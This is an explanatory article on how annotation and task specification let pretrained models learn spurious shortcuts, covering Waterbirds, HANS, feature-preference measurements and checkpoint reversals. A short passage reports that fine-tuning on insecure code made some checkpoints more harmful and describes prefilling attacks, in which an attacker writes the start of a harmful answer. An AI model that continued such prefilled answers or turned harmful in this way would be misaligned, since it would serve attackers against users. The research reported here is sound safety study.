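# How data annotation and task specification shape what pretrained models learn, including spurious shortcuts

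## Why a few labelled examples leave the task open

A pretrained model is a neural network that has been trained on a large, general dataset, such as web text or millions of photographs, and can then be adapted to a particular task. Language models learn in this first stage by predicting missing or following words, so nobody has to label the text. Adaptation needs much less data and takes one of two main forms. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of the task and changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In-context learning puts the examples into the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that fine-tuning usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, while its own prompts typically held 10 to 100. Few-shot learning, in the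 broad sense, is adaptation by either method with a handful to a few hundred labelled examples.

Labels come from annotation, in which people, often crowdworkers hired online, attach the desired answer to each example or write an example to fit a given answer. The examples, labels, instructions, words used as labels and any rewards together form the task specification, which is the model's only information about what its users want. A short specification nearly always fits several rules, and one of them may be a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data because of an accidental pattern and fails when that pattern no longer holds.

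### Two rules that fit the same labels

*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a classifier trained on red squares and blue circles. If the classifier is then given a blue square, a rule based on shape would group it with the squares, while a rule based on colour would group it with the circles. Both rules classify every training image correctly, so those images alone can't determine which rule is intended.

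More formally, let the data be n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) of inputs and labels. The task is ambiguous if there are two rules h₁ and h₂ such that

h₁(xᵢ) = h₂(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n, but h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for some other input x.

More than one rule fits almost any labelled dataset, since one can always invent a rule that matches the labels but gives absurd answers on other inputs. Task ambiguity becomes a practical problem when a model could plausibly learn either of two rules and will be used on inputs where they disagree. If the intended task is to sort by shape, then shape is the core feature and colour is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but isn't part of the task. A blue square is a disambiguating example because its shape predicts one label and its colour predicts another.

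In an ambiguous task, the question itself is unclear. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with an ambiguous input, such as a sentence in which a nurse hands a doctor "her phone". The question of whose phone it is is clear, but the sentence lacks the information to answer it. With the blue square, the picture is clear but the question is missing. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, uses terms from logic to describe this gap. A task has an intensional definition, which describes the relation between input and output, and an extensional definition, which is the list of labelled pairs. A model trained on labels alone gets the list without the description that people have in mind.

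### Birds and backgrounds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the standard test bed for this problem. Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph from an existing collection and pasted onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to label the bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

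Bird type and background divide the images into four groups. The two mismatched ones, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, are the minority groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

A rule that classifies the bird using only the background is right whenever the two match and wrong whenever they do not, so its accuracy on any mixture of the groups is the share of examples in which they match.

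| Rule | Data mixed like the training set | Balanced test set | Minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only (if perfect) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Background only | 95% | 50% | 0% |

A developer who tested the model on held-out training data would see 95% accuracy and might well be satisfied. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious feature. The background rule's worst-group accuracy is zero.

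Real networks fall between the two rows of the table. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a pretrained image network, on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, it fitted every training image, including the mismatched ones. Its average test accuracy was 97.3% (with the groups weighted as in training), but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. The network had evidently learned something about birds, but it had also learned to rely on the background.

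### The odds of drawing no counterexample

The full Waterbirds training set contains about 240 images whose background doesn't match the bird, which show that the label refers to the bird, but a few-shot sample may contain none. If 5% of the images in a pool are mismatched, the chance that n images drawn at random include no mismatched ones is 0.95ⁿ, or about 44% for 16 images and 4% for 64. Someone would need to label 59 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one mismatched image.

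These figures assume a pool in which counterexamples are relatively common. If the correlation were 99% instead of 95%, 64 randomly chosen labelled examples would contain no counterexample 53% of the time. One kind of mismatch can also be missing even when the other is present. At the training set's own frequencies, 64 randomly chosen examples include no waterbird on land about 47% of the time.

When the labelled examples include no counterexample, the bird rule and the background rule fit the labels equally well. Which rule the model learns then depends on its feature preference, its tendency to use one feature over another when both predict the labels. Researchers can measure this preference.

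### Why one counterexample may not be enough

Sixteen random labels include at most one mismatched bird about 81% of the time. One such bird rules out labelling by background alone, but not labelling by background with an exception for that image. This second rule fits every label but still fails on new mismatched birds, and a large network can learn it by memorising the exception.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that networks big enough to fit all their training labels tend towards solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. Suppose the background is obvious in every picture but doesn't match the bird in 5% of them, while the bird is too small or blurred to identify in 10%. A network that relies on the bird must memorise 10% of the pictures, but one that relies on the background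 must memorise only 5%, so training tends to favour the background. In their Waterbirds experiments, which trained simple classifiers on features from a pretrained network, a small model with 90 features had a worst-group error of 26.6%. Models large enough to fit every training label had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%, even though the training gave extra weight to the minority groups. In simulations, the harm from size disappeared once the majority and minority groups were equally large.

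Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) show in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* how memorizing examples can leave a model relying on a spurious feature. In their setup, which they illustrate with cows on grass and camels on sand, each input has a core feature that follows the label y, a spurious feature that follows an attribute a, and noise specific to that example. The attribute agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and half the time at test, and they scale up the spurious feature so that the model learns it sooner. Without the noise, the model first learns the spurious feature and gets the minority examples wrong, where a and y disagree, and those errors then push it towards the core feature. With the noise, the model can fit the minority examples by memorizing their noise, so the training error falls to zero and no errors remain to drive further learning. For a linear model with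 many examples and enough noise dimensions, they prove that predictions on new inputs follow a instead of y with probability approaching one.

That theorem describes an extreme, and results on a real network are more mixed. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) switched off up to three channels (groups of units that share a filter) in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Training accuracy shifted by as much as 12 percentage points on the minority groups, against about 2 on the majority groups, which fits the idea that a few parts of the network store the exceptions. But the network correctly labelled only 47.8% of landbirds on water in training and 35.7% at test. Memorisation can account for the 12-point gap between those figures, but most of the failure was already present in training, where the network had not learned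 these birds. In-context learning changes no weights, so this explanation does not directly apply to it.

### Word overlap in language

The best-studied case in text is natural language inference (NLI). The model classifies a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, by whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The main training set is MultiNLI (MNLI), a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs. To build it, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*) showed crowdworkers a premise and asked for one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

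McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on such data were using word overlap, answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. This rule works for the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The doctors visited". It fails if the hypothesis is instead "The lawyer visited the doctors", which has the same words as the premise but does not follow from it.

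The MNLI training data contains 2,158 cases that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". These cases are weaker evidence against the rule, because a model can fit them by keeping the rule and adding an exception for negation.

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) was built to find out which rule models had learned. It is a challenge set, a test that combines examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer with matching examples on which it gives the right one. Its 30,000 sentence pairs were generated from templates and cover word overlap and two narrower versions of that shortcut. The strongest model tested was BERT, a pretrained language model from Google. It scored well on ordinary MNLI test data but 0% on pairs that merely swap subject and object,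 as in the example of the doctors and the lawyer.

I think BERT's failures on HANS come mainly from the labelled examples rather than the model, because adding HANS-like examples to the training set reduced them. McCoy and colleagues also point out that BERT does well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the information and had not learned to use it for this task. However, a model that received the grammatical structure of each sentence as part of its input did better on some of the HANS cases after training on the same MNLI data, so the labels did carry some signal.

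*UNMASK* (2026), a study of methods for discovering shortcuts, replicated the BERT result. The model scored 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS as a whole, and 9.5% (± 9.8 points) on the overlap cases where the shortcut fails. Larger models can do better on HANS. The 530-billion-parameter model in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) scored 51.6% with no examples in its prompt and 73.2% with several.

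### Shortcut learning and underspecification

Researchers had long studied such failures under names such as dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought this work together and defined shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In one example, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

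*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. Which predictor it returns can then depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. The paper distinguishes this from cases in which a spurious feature does improve held-out accuracy. For example, surgeons' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions carry a doctor's judgement that may not be recoverable from the rest of the image, so the most accurate predictor on that data has to use them. Every training run should then show the same defect, rather than differing from run to run as it does under underspecification.

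Models trained on the same labelled examples can behave very differently on new ones. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy on the subject-object swaps in HANS ranged from 0% to 66%. These models are about as close as practice comes to the h₁ and h₂ of the definition.

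The seed used in pretraining matters too, at least in small models. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on artificial statements about the geometry of cities, varying only the seed, and then fine-tuned each one on a new task using cities from the same part of the world. The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 on combinations of cities from different parts of the world.

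### Three choices that narrow the task

Adding more data of the same kind does not reliably fix the problem. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcut opportunities persist even when datasets grow by orders of magnitude. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 spurious patterns and found that even the best of them often relied on such patterns. The specification has to include something that distinguishes the intended rule from others that fit the same examples, and its writers can provide this in three ways.

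The people who build a dataset decide how the labels are made. The MNLI crowdworkers wrote hypotheses on request, so their writing habits went into the data along with the answers. Dataset builders also decide which examples to label, and need not choose at random. Tamkin and colleagues found that pretrained models allowed to pick their own examples chose birds on mismatched backgrounds far more often than random drawing would. Dataset builders also decide how to describe the task. The instruction "Sort these by shape" settles where the blue square goes without another label. But if a description leaves something out, the gap may go unnoticed because the model still behaves consistently. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models deliberately incomplete versions of short programming problems. For between 50% and 73% of the problems in one benchmark, depending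 on the model, all ten programs sampled from a model behaved identically.

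## Which features pretrained models prefer when several fit the labels

A model's answers on disambiguating examples, such as the blue square, reveal its feature preference. This preference is one kind of inductive bias, which is anything that leads a learner to favour some solutions over others. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that every learner, human or machine, needs such biases to choose among possible solutions. A feature preference does harm only when it favours a feature that the task's designers did not intend.

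### How to measure a preference

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured which of two features two versions of GPT-3 preferred when both fit the labels. They took a dataset with its own task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, and picked a second feature to compete with it, such as whether the review was about a film or a restaurant. They then drew 16 examples on which the two features agreed: eight positive film reviews labeled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews labeled 0. The labels were only digits, so they gave no hint of the task.

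With these 16 examples in its prompt, the model labelled 1,200 new reviews on which the features disagreed. Half were positive restaurant reviews and half were negative film reviews. Let h₁ be the rule based on the dataset's own task, h₂ the competing rule, and f(x) the model's answer for review x. For either rule h,

h-accuracy = (number of test items x for which f(x) = h(x)) / (number of test items).

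There are two labels, and the two rules assign different labels to every test item, so the two accuracies add up to 100%. A model that follows sentiment on 1,080 of the 1,200 reviews has an h₁-accuracy of 90% and an h₂-accuracy of 10%. Si and colleagues averaged the results over three random sets of examples, shuffled their order, and corrected for any tendency to favour one label regardless of the input.

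A score near 50% is hard to interpret because a model that uses both features about equally would get the same score as one that guesses or always answers 1. Si and colleagues avoided smaller models mainly because these often did no better than chance on tasks such as NLI.

### What GPT-3 preferred

One version, davinci, was a base model, which had only been pretrained. The other, text-davinci-002, had also been instruction-tuned, meaning it was trained further to follow instructions. The table gives each version's h₁-accuracy, which is how often it followed the dataset's own task instead of the competing feature.

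| Dataset's own task | Competing feature | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Final punctuation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Sentiment | Length | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Sentiment | Film or restaurant | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Entailment | Genre of the text | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| Entailment | Word overlap | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Entailment | Length of the hypothesis | 47.7% | 72.7% |
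| Entailment | Negation in the hypothesis | 58.1% | 65.3% |
| Answer to a yes/no question | Word overlap | 41.1% | 71.3% |
| Toxicity of a comment | Words in capitals | 32.4% | 48.8% |

Both models almost always followed sentiment over punctuation or length. On tasks with pairs of texts, Si and colleagues concluded that the base model generally preferred shallow features, while the instruction-tuned model preferred the dataset's own task. The instruction-tuned model did so for every pair of features they tested. The conclusion about the base model needs some qualification, because its strongest preference was for genre (government documents versus fiction or telephone calls), which reflects content as much as surface form. It had a weaker preference for word overlap, was close to even on length, and slightly favoured entailment over negation.

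The comparison cannot show whether instruction tuning caused the difference, because the two models also had different pretraining data. Instruction tuning could have contributed, since that model may well have seen similar tasks during it. Si and colleagues also tried changing the prompt, which shifted many preferences but worked least well against strong ones.

These results come from old models, which Si and colleagues queried in January 2023. Nobody seems to have directly repeated the work on models from 2025 or 2026, and *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) still illustrates the subject with GPT models that favour sentiment over lexical markers. The individual percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the method and the question of where such preferences come from apply to any model.

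### Features that are easy to extract

In these tests both features predict the labels perfectly, so predictive power cannot explain why a model uses one rather than the other. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates a feature's predictivity, the probability that it indicates the correct label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input.

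Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data in which each input combined a core feature with a shortcut feature. Multiplying a feature by an amplification factor made it larger in the input without making it more informative. The core feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time, and the shortcut was never more reliable than that. Because both features were imperfect, even an ideal classifier would use both to some extent. They therefore defined shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's reliance on it.

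When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Linear models had relatively little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and adding layers increased it.

Hermann and colleagues also derived the direction of the bias for a simplified, very wide network with one nonlinear layer. Let a₁ and a₂ be the amplifications of two features, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the distances of their class averages from zero, which increase with predictivity. The network is biased towards the more available feature when

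(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂) > 0.

If the features are equally predictive, μ₁ = μ₂ and the expression is positive whenever the amplifications differ, which means the model is biased toward the more available feature. If one feature is 90% predictive and the other 85%, their μ values are about 1.28 and 1.04, and the bias favors the less predictive feature once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size. Hermann and colleagues used an amplification ratio of 64 to study the effect of depth.

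Size is one thing that makes a feature more available in images. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the network in the earlier Waterbirds experiments, to classify pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. It relied too heavily on whichever shape was larger. On images from Waterbirds, making the background more predictive lowered accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds far more than it would for an ideal classifier. Accuracy on those birds rose when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. They saw similar effects in networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

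Whether a feature becomes a shortcut therefore depends on which other features fit the labels. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) also defines shortcut bias by comparing two features, and notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

### Predicting how many counterexamples a language model needs

A sentence has no obvious counterpart to the size of a shape in a picture, so Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured how easily a pretrained model could learn to detect each feature. They trained the model to detect the feature on successively larger blocks of data and added up the bits needed to transmit the correct labels, given the model's predictions at each stage. This total, the description length, is small for features the model learns quickly,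 and they called such features highly extractable.

They then built 20 small grammar tasks in which a core feature and a spurious feature went together. In one, the model had to decide whether a verb agreed with its subject, as in "The teachers of the lawyer sing". In the grammatical training sentences, the noun just before the verb was singular, like "lawyer" here. A counterexample is "The teachers of the lawyer sings", which has the singular noun but is ungrammatical. Lovering and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples in the training set from zero to half, and recorded the smallest share at which the fine-tuned model solved the task almost perfectly.

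The easier the core feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, both pretrained language models. In some tasks the core feature was easier to extract, and the models learned the intended rule with no counterexamples. At the other extreme, a small network without pretraining had to check whether the first and last numbers of a sequence matched, an artificial task. It kept using the spurious feature even when a large share of the training examples contradicted it.

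This helps to explain why BERT failed on HANS even though other researchers could recover who did what to whom from its internal representations with more than 90% accuracy. Word overlap may have been much easier to use. Lovering and colleagues stress that they found a correlation and have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same pattern when models are trained with rewards instead of labels.

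### Learning which features matter

Extractability depends on pretraining, but a model may be able to detect a feature long before it tends to use it. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this by pretraining twelve versions of the language model RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public version, trained on roughly 30 billion words.

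Each model then learned 20 ambiguous tasks, which paired one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. For example, in every sentence labeled 1, the main verb might end in "-ing" and "the" might come before "a". In the test sentences, the two features predicted opposite labels. Unlike Si and colleagues, Warstadt and colleagues first checked that a model could learn each feature on its own and discarded results where it could not. This removes most of the doubt about mid-range scores.

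Most models passed these checks, even those with little pretraining, though two of the linguistic features required about 100 million words. Yet all twelve of the newly trained models generally followed the surface feature when both fit the labels. Only the public RoBERTa often preferred the linguistic feature, and even it followed the surface feature much of the time. It usually ignored the presence of the word "the" but tended to follow capitalisation. Sentence length had little effect on most of the models, as with GPT-3 in the sentiment tests.

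More pretraining also reduced the number of counterexamples needed. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic rule when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the surface rule. Those with 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those with 1 million never fully switched. In one task the public RoBERTa, pretrained on 30 billion words, needed only 10 counterexamples among 10,000. Its pretraining data also differed in type, because it included news and web text as well as encyclopedia articles and books.

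### Sudden reversals during pretraining

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that a single model's preference for deeper features does not grow steadily as it trains. Readers might assume steady growth from Warstadt and colleagues' results, but that study compared separate models, each at the end of its pretraining. Wen, Wu and colleagues tested checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, from two families of language models, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). The developers of both have released all their training data and intermediate checkpoints.

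Each of six tests sets a surface pattern against the real task:

| Test | What the prompt contains | Answer from the surface pattern | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped, then a favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answer | Equations whose solution is always 83, then −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answer | 32 sums whose answers run from 1 to 32, then 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |
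| Plausible claims | Obviously true and obviously false claims, then the claim that Mercury's day is longer than its year | False | True |
| Intuitive answer | A bat and a ball cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more; the price of the ball | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Hidden identity | At least 90 facts about an unnamed historical figure, then a question whose answer depends on who it is | None fixed in advance | The fact about that person |

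In the repeated-answer, successive-answer and plausible-claims tests, as in the experiments on GPT-3, two rules fit all the examples but give different answers on the test item. The flipped-label test is slightly different, since its examples contradict what the model learned in pretraining, and the intuitive-answer test has no examples.

In the successive-answer test, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0% at 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Within about 40 billion tokens, under 2% of its training to that point, the model switched from doing the sums to continuing the count and back. Similar reversals occurred in the other tests and in Apertus. On the hidden-identity test, OLMo3-32B could name one of the figures about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on questions that depended on the identity swung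 between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

Noise probably does not explain the swings, because the same checkpoints performed steadily on ten ordinary datasets, including sentiment classification and mathematical word problems. For every test except hidden identity, Wen and colleagues also compared the probabilities the model gave to the two candidate answers, so badly formatted replies could not have caused the swings there. The gap between the two probabilities swung as well, so the swings did not arise merely because accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong.

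Unstable training could also cause the swings, because a model's weights can bounce around as it learns. Wen and colleagues trained a checkpoint for one more step, and the probabilities hardly changed, even at a high learning rate. This rules out jitter between steps but not slower drift, since 20 billion tokens cover many steps. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints along the curve, which should smooth out such drift, reduced the swings but did not remove them. Too little training is also an unlikely cause, because the models had seen between 9 and 90 times as much data as a standard rule recommends for their size. All the checkpoints came from a stage with randomly shuffled data, which rules out a planned change in the data mixture.

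Wen and colleagues suggest instead that general methods compete for a network's limited capacity with the shallow ones it learned early on, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which prevail. They have some evidence for the role of data, described below, but the competition inside the network remains a conjecture.

Increasing model size reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. OLMo3-32B followed the intended task more often than OLMo3-7B, which stayed near 0% on one version of the repeated-answer test throughout pretraining. Larger models still reversed, but on harder tasks. They also use more computation per token, and when Wen and colleagues compared models at equal total computation, the larger ones had no advantage.

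A checkpoint's behaviour on one dataset also poorly predicted its behaviour on another. Across checkpoints, the correlation was only 0.43 between two collections of film reviews with flipped labels, and close to zero between sentiment and topic datasets. Paraphrases of the same reviews gave strongly correlated results. Whether a model prefers deep or shallow features therefore depends on the features being compared, the kind of text and the point in training.

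### Choosing a checkpoint by its preferences

These reversals matter for fine-tuning because a model can learn different things from the same labelled data depending on when its pretraining stopped. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints on the same examples of insecure code, some checkpoints became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, while others became slightly less likely to.

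Wen and colleagues then used their tests to choose a starting point. They picked two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one with consistently high scores (at 4.5 trillion tokens) and one with low scores (at 4.9 trillion), and gave both the same further training:

- After fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 29.8% for the later one.
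- After general fine-tuning that included some safety examples, it resisted 53% of prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The later checkpoint resisted 21%.

The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final checkpoints from pretraining and the next training stage, although further training had improved performance on material like the fine-tuning data. This result is promising, but it comes from a single training run, and the two checkpoints were extreme cases. The tests take little compute because they need only prompts, but they require intermediate checkpoints, which few developers publish.

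A quicker method would be to look for signs of simplicity inside the network, on the theory that simpler solutions generalise better. Wen and colleagues tried seven such measures, whose average correlations with test performance ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. For comparison, picking the best layer for a random measure gave a correlation of 0.4.

### Diverse data and the choice of rule

To test whether data drives the reversals, Wen and colleagues identified stretches of data from the original training run that had pushed OLMo3-32B towards counting up, the surface pattern, or towards doing the sums. They then continued training an intermediate checkpoint on each kind. Training on data that had favoured counting kept the model counting up, training on data that had favoured arithmetic kept it doing the sums, and training on a random sample left it switching between the two. The experiment was small,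 used only one test, and didn't establish what the data that favoured arithmetic had in common.

Diversity is one property that could matter. Li and Webb (2026) examined it in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained small networks from scratch on sequences of arbitrary tokens that follow one of two patterns, ABA or ABB. With words in place of the tokens, a prompt might be "cat dog cat sun moon", and the correct continuation is "sun" because the first three words follow ABA.

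In the most biased version of the training data, half the tokens appeared only in the A role and half only in the B role. A network could therefore fit every training example either by learning the pattern or by memorising each token's role. At test time Li and Webb reversed the roles, so that memorised roles gave the wrong answer. Networks trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed this test, but those trained with much larger vocabularies passed, even though the tokens' roles were just as predictable. Li and Webb had expected this. They reasoned that a larger vocabulary makes the shortcut less workable because there are more roles to memorise, while the pattern stays the same.

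Researchers also looked for the rule inside the networks by replacing the internal signal for one pattern with the signal for the other and counting how often the answer switched to match. When tokens had no fixed roles, the answer switched in 5% of cases with 100 tokens and two patterns, and in nearly all cases with 500 tokens or more. With 100 tokens, raising the number of patterns from two to ten increased the rate from 5% to 95%. Plain networks without attention, the mechanism by which language models relate words to one another, showed the same dependence on diversity, so the architecture was not responsible for the effect.

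Li and Webb acknowledge that it is unclear how far this applies to large language models, which learn from mixed data in several stages of training. Even their small networks did not always need diversity to learn the rule. Networks with small vocabularies first solved the task using statistics about the tokens, and switched to the pattern only long after their accuracy had stopped improving.

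## How few-shot prompting and fine-tuning pick up shortcuts

Labelled examples can change which features a pretrained model relies on. More examples usually raise accuracy on ordinary test data, but in several studies they also made models rely more on a shortcut.

### Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, traced this process in RoBERTa-large, which has about 350 million parameters. RoBERTa learned in pretraining to fill in missing words, so they turned each NLI pair into a sentence with a gap, such as "The managers near the scientist resigned? ___, the scientist resigned". They used the model's probabilities for "yes", "maybe" and "no" in the gap as its probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction. The model can answer in this format without any labelled examples, which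 gives a baseline.

They then fine-tuned the model on 16 to 512 examples per label, drawing five random samples at each size, and tested it on ordinary MNLI data and on HANS, the word-overlap challenge set. They did the same with SNLI, an older NLI dataset, using the Scramble Test as the challenge set, and with QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora labeled as duplicates or not, using PAWS. Both challenge sets contain pairs that share most of their words but can differ in meaning.

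| Test data | No examples | 512 per label | 512 per label, with weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| HANS (challenge set) | 62.6 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Scramble Test (challenge set) | 64.7 | 50.1 | 55.4 |
| QQP | 35.4 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| PAWS (challenge set) | 51.8 | 29.6 | 37.1 |

The scores are median accuracies, except those for QQP and PAWS, which are F1 scores and penalise both missed duplicates and false alarms. Fine-tuning raised every ordinary score by more than 30 points and lowered every challenge score.

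Overall accuracy on HANS shows little of the change, because half of its pairs are entailments and a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. On the word-overlap part of HANS, accuracy on the entailments reached 100% as the training samples grew, while median accuracy on the pairs that contradict the shortcut fell below 10%.

Utama and colleagues see this as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys an ability the network already had. A small sample does little to keep the model using word order. At the rates McCoy and colleagues counted in MNLI, 1,536 random pairs (512 for each of three labels) would include about eight that support the overlap rule and only about one that contradicts it. Changing the number of passes over the same examples did not change the pattern, so the amount of data probably matters more than the number of training steps.

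### A penalty for moving the weights

If forgetting is the problem, it should help to keep the weights close to their pretrained values. Utama and colleagues therefore trained the model to minimise

L = α L_FT + (1 − α) (λ/2) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_FT is the usual loss on the labelled examples, θᵢ is a weight's current value and θᵢ* is its pretrained value. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Training gradually shifts this balance towards the labels. The method is a simplified form of elastic weight consolidation, which protects each weight according to its importance for the original task. Estimating that importance requires samples of the original training data, so the simplified version treats all weights alike.

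As the last column of the table shows, the penalty raised scores on the challenge sets by 5 to 8 points and lowered scores on ordinary data by 0.5 to 1.6 points. It recovered about two-thirds of the loss on HANS but only about a third on the other two challenge sets, so either the penalty doesn't fully preserve the old behaviour or forgetting explains only part of the loss. The penalty's advantage on HANS was largest at intermediate sample sizes, such as 32 examples per label.

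Freezing the network's lower layers was a less reliable alternative. With the first 18 layers fixed, the model scored 61.6% on HANS, but its MNLI accuracy dropped to 76.5% and its Scramble Test score fell to 45.3%, lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Larger models and full datasets

Accuracy on HANS can recover as more data are added. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned several models on all of MNLI, including its few hundred counterexamples. RoBERTa-large, which fell below 10% in the few-shot experiments, got 81.4% of the contradicting overlap pairs right after one pass and 92.4% after six. The smaller RoBERTa-base rose from 9.7% to 76.8% over the same passes.

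Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by subtracting accuracy on contradicting pairs from accuracy on supporting pairs. This measure can overstate improvement. For BERT-base, the difference shrank from 93.7 to 18.5 points with longer training, but accuracy on supporting pairs fell from 97.3% to 62.0%. Average accuracy over both kinds of pairs rose only from about 50% to 53%, so most of the change came from the model answering "entailment" less often rather than learning to tell the pairs apart. On PAWS, RoBERTa-large was still right on only 23.9% of the pairs that contradict the shortcut after six passes through QQP.

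Model size can also matter when there are few training examples. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned seven OPT language models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on up to 128 examples. Adding examples helped the larger models on HANS but not the smallest ones. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difference from Utama and colleagues' result to the small size of RoBERTa-large. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways. OPT predicts the next word, whereas RoBERTa fills gaps, and Mosbach and colleagues removed the neutral pairs from MNLI.

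### Triggers planted in a prompt

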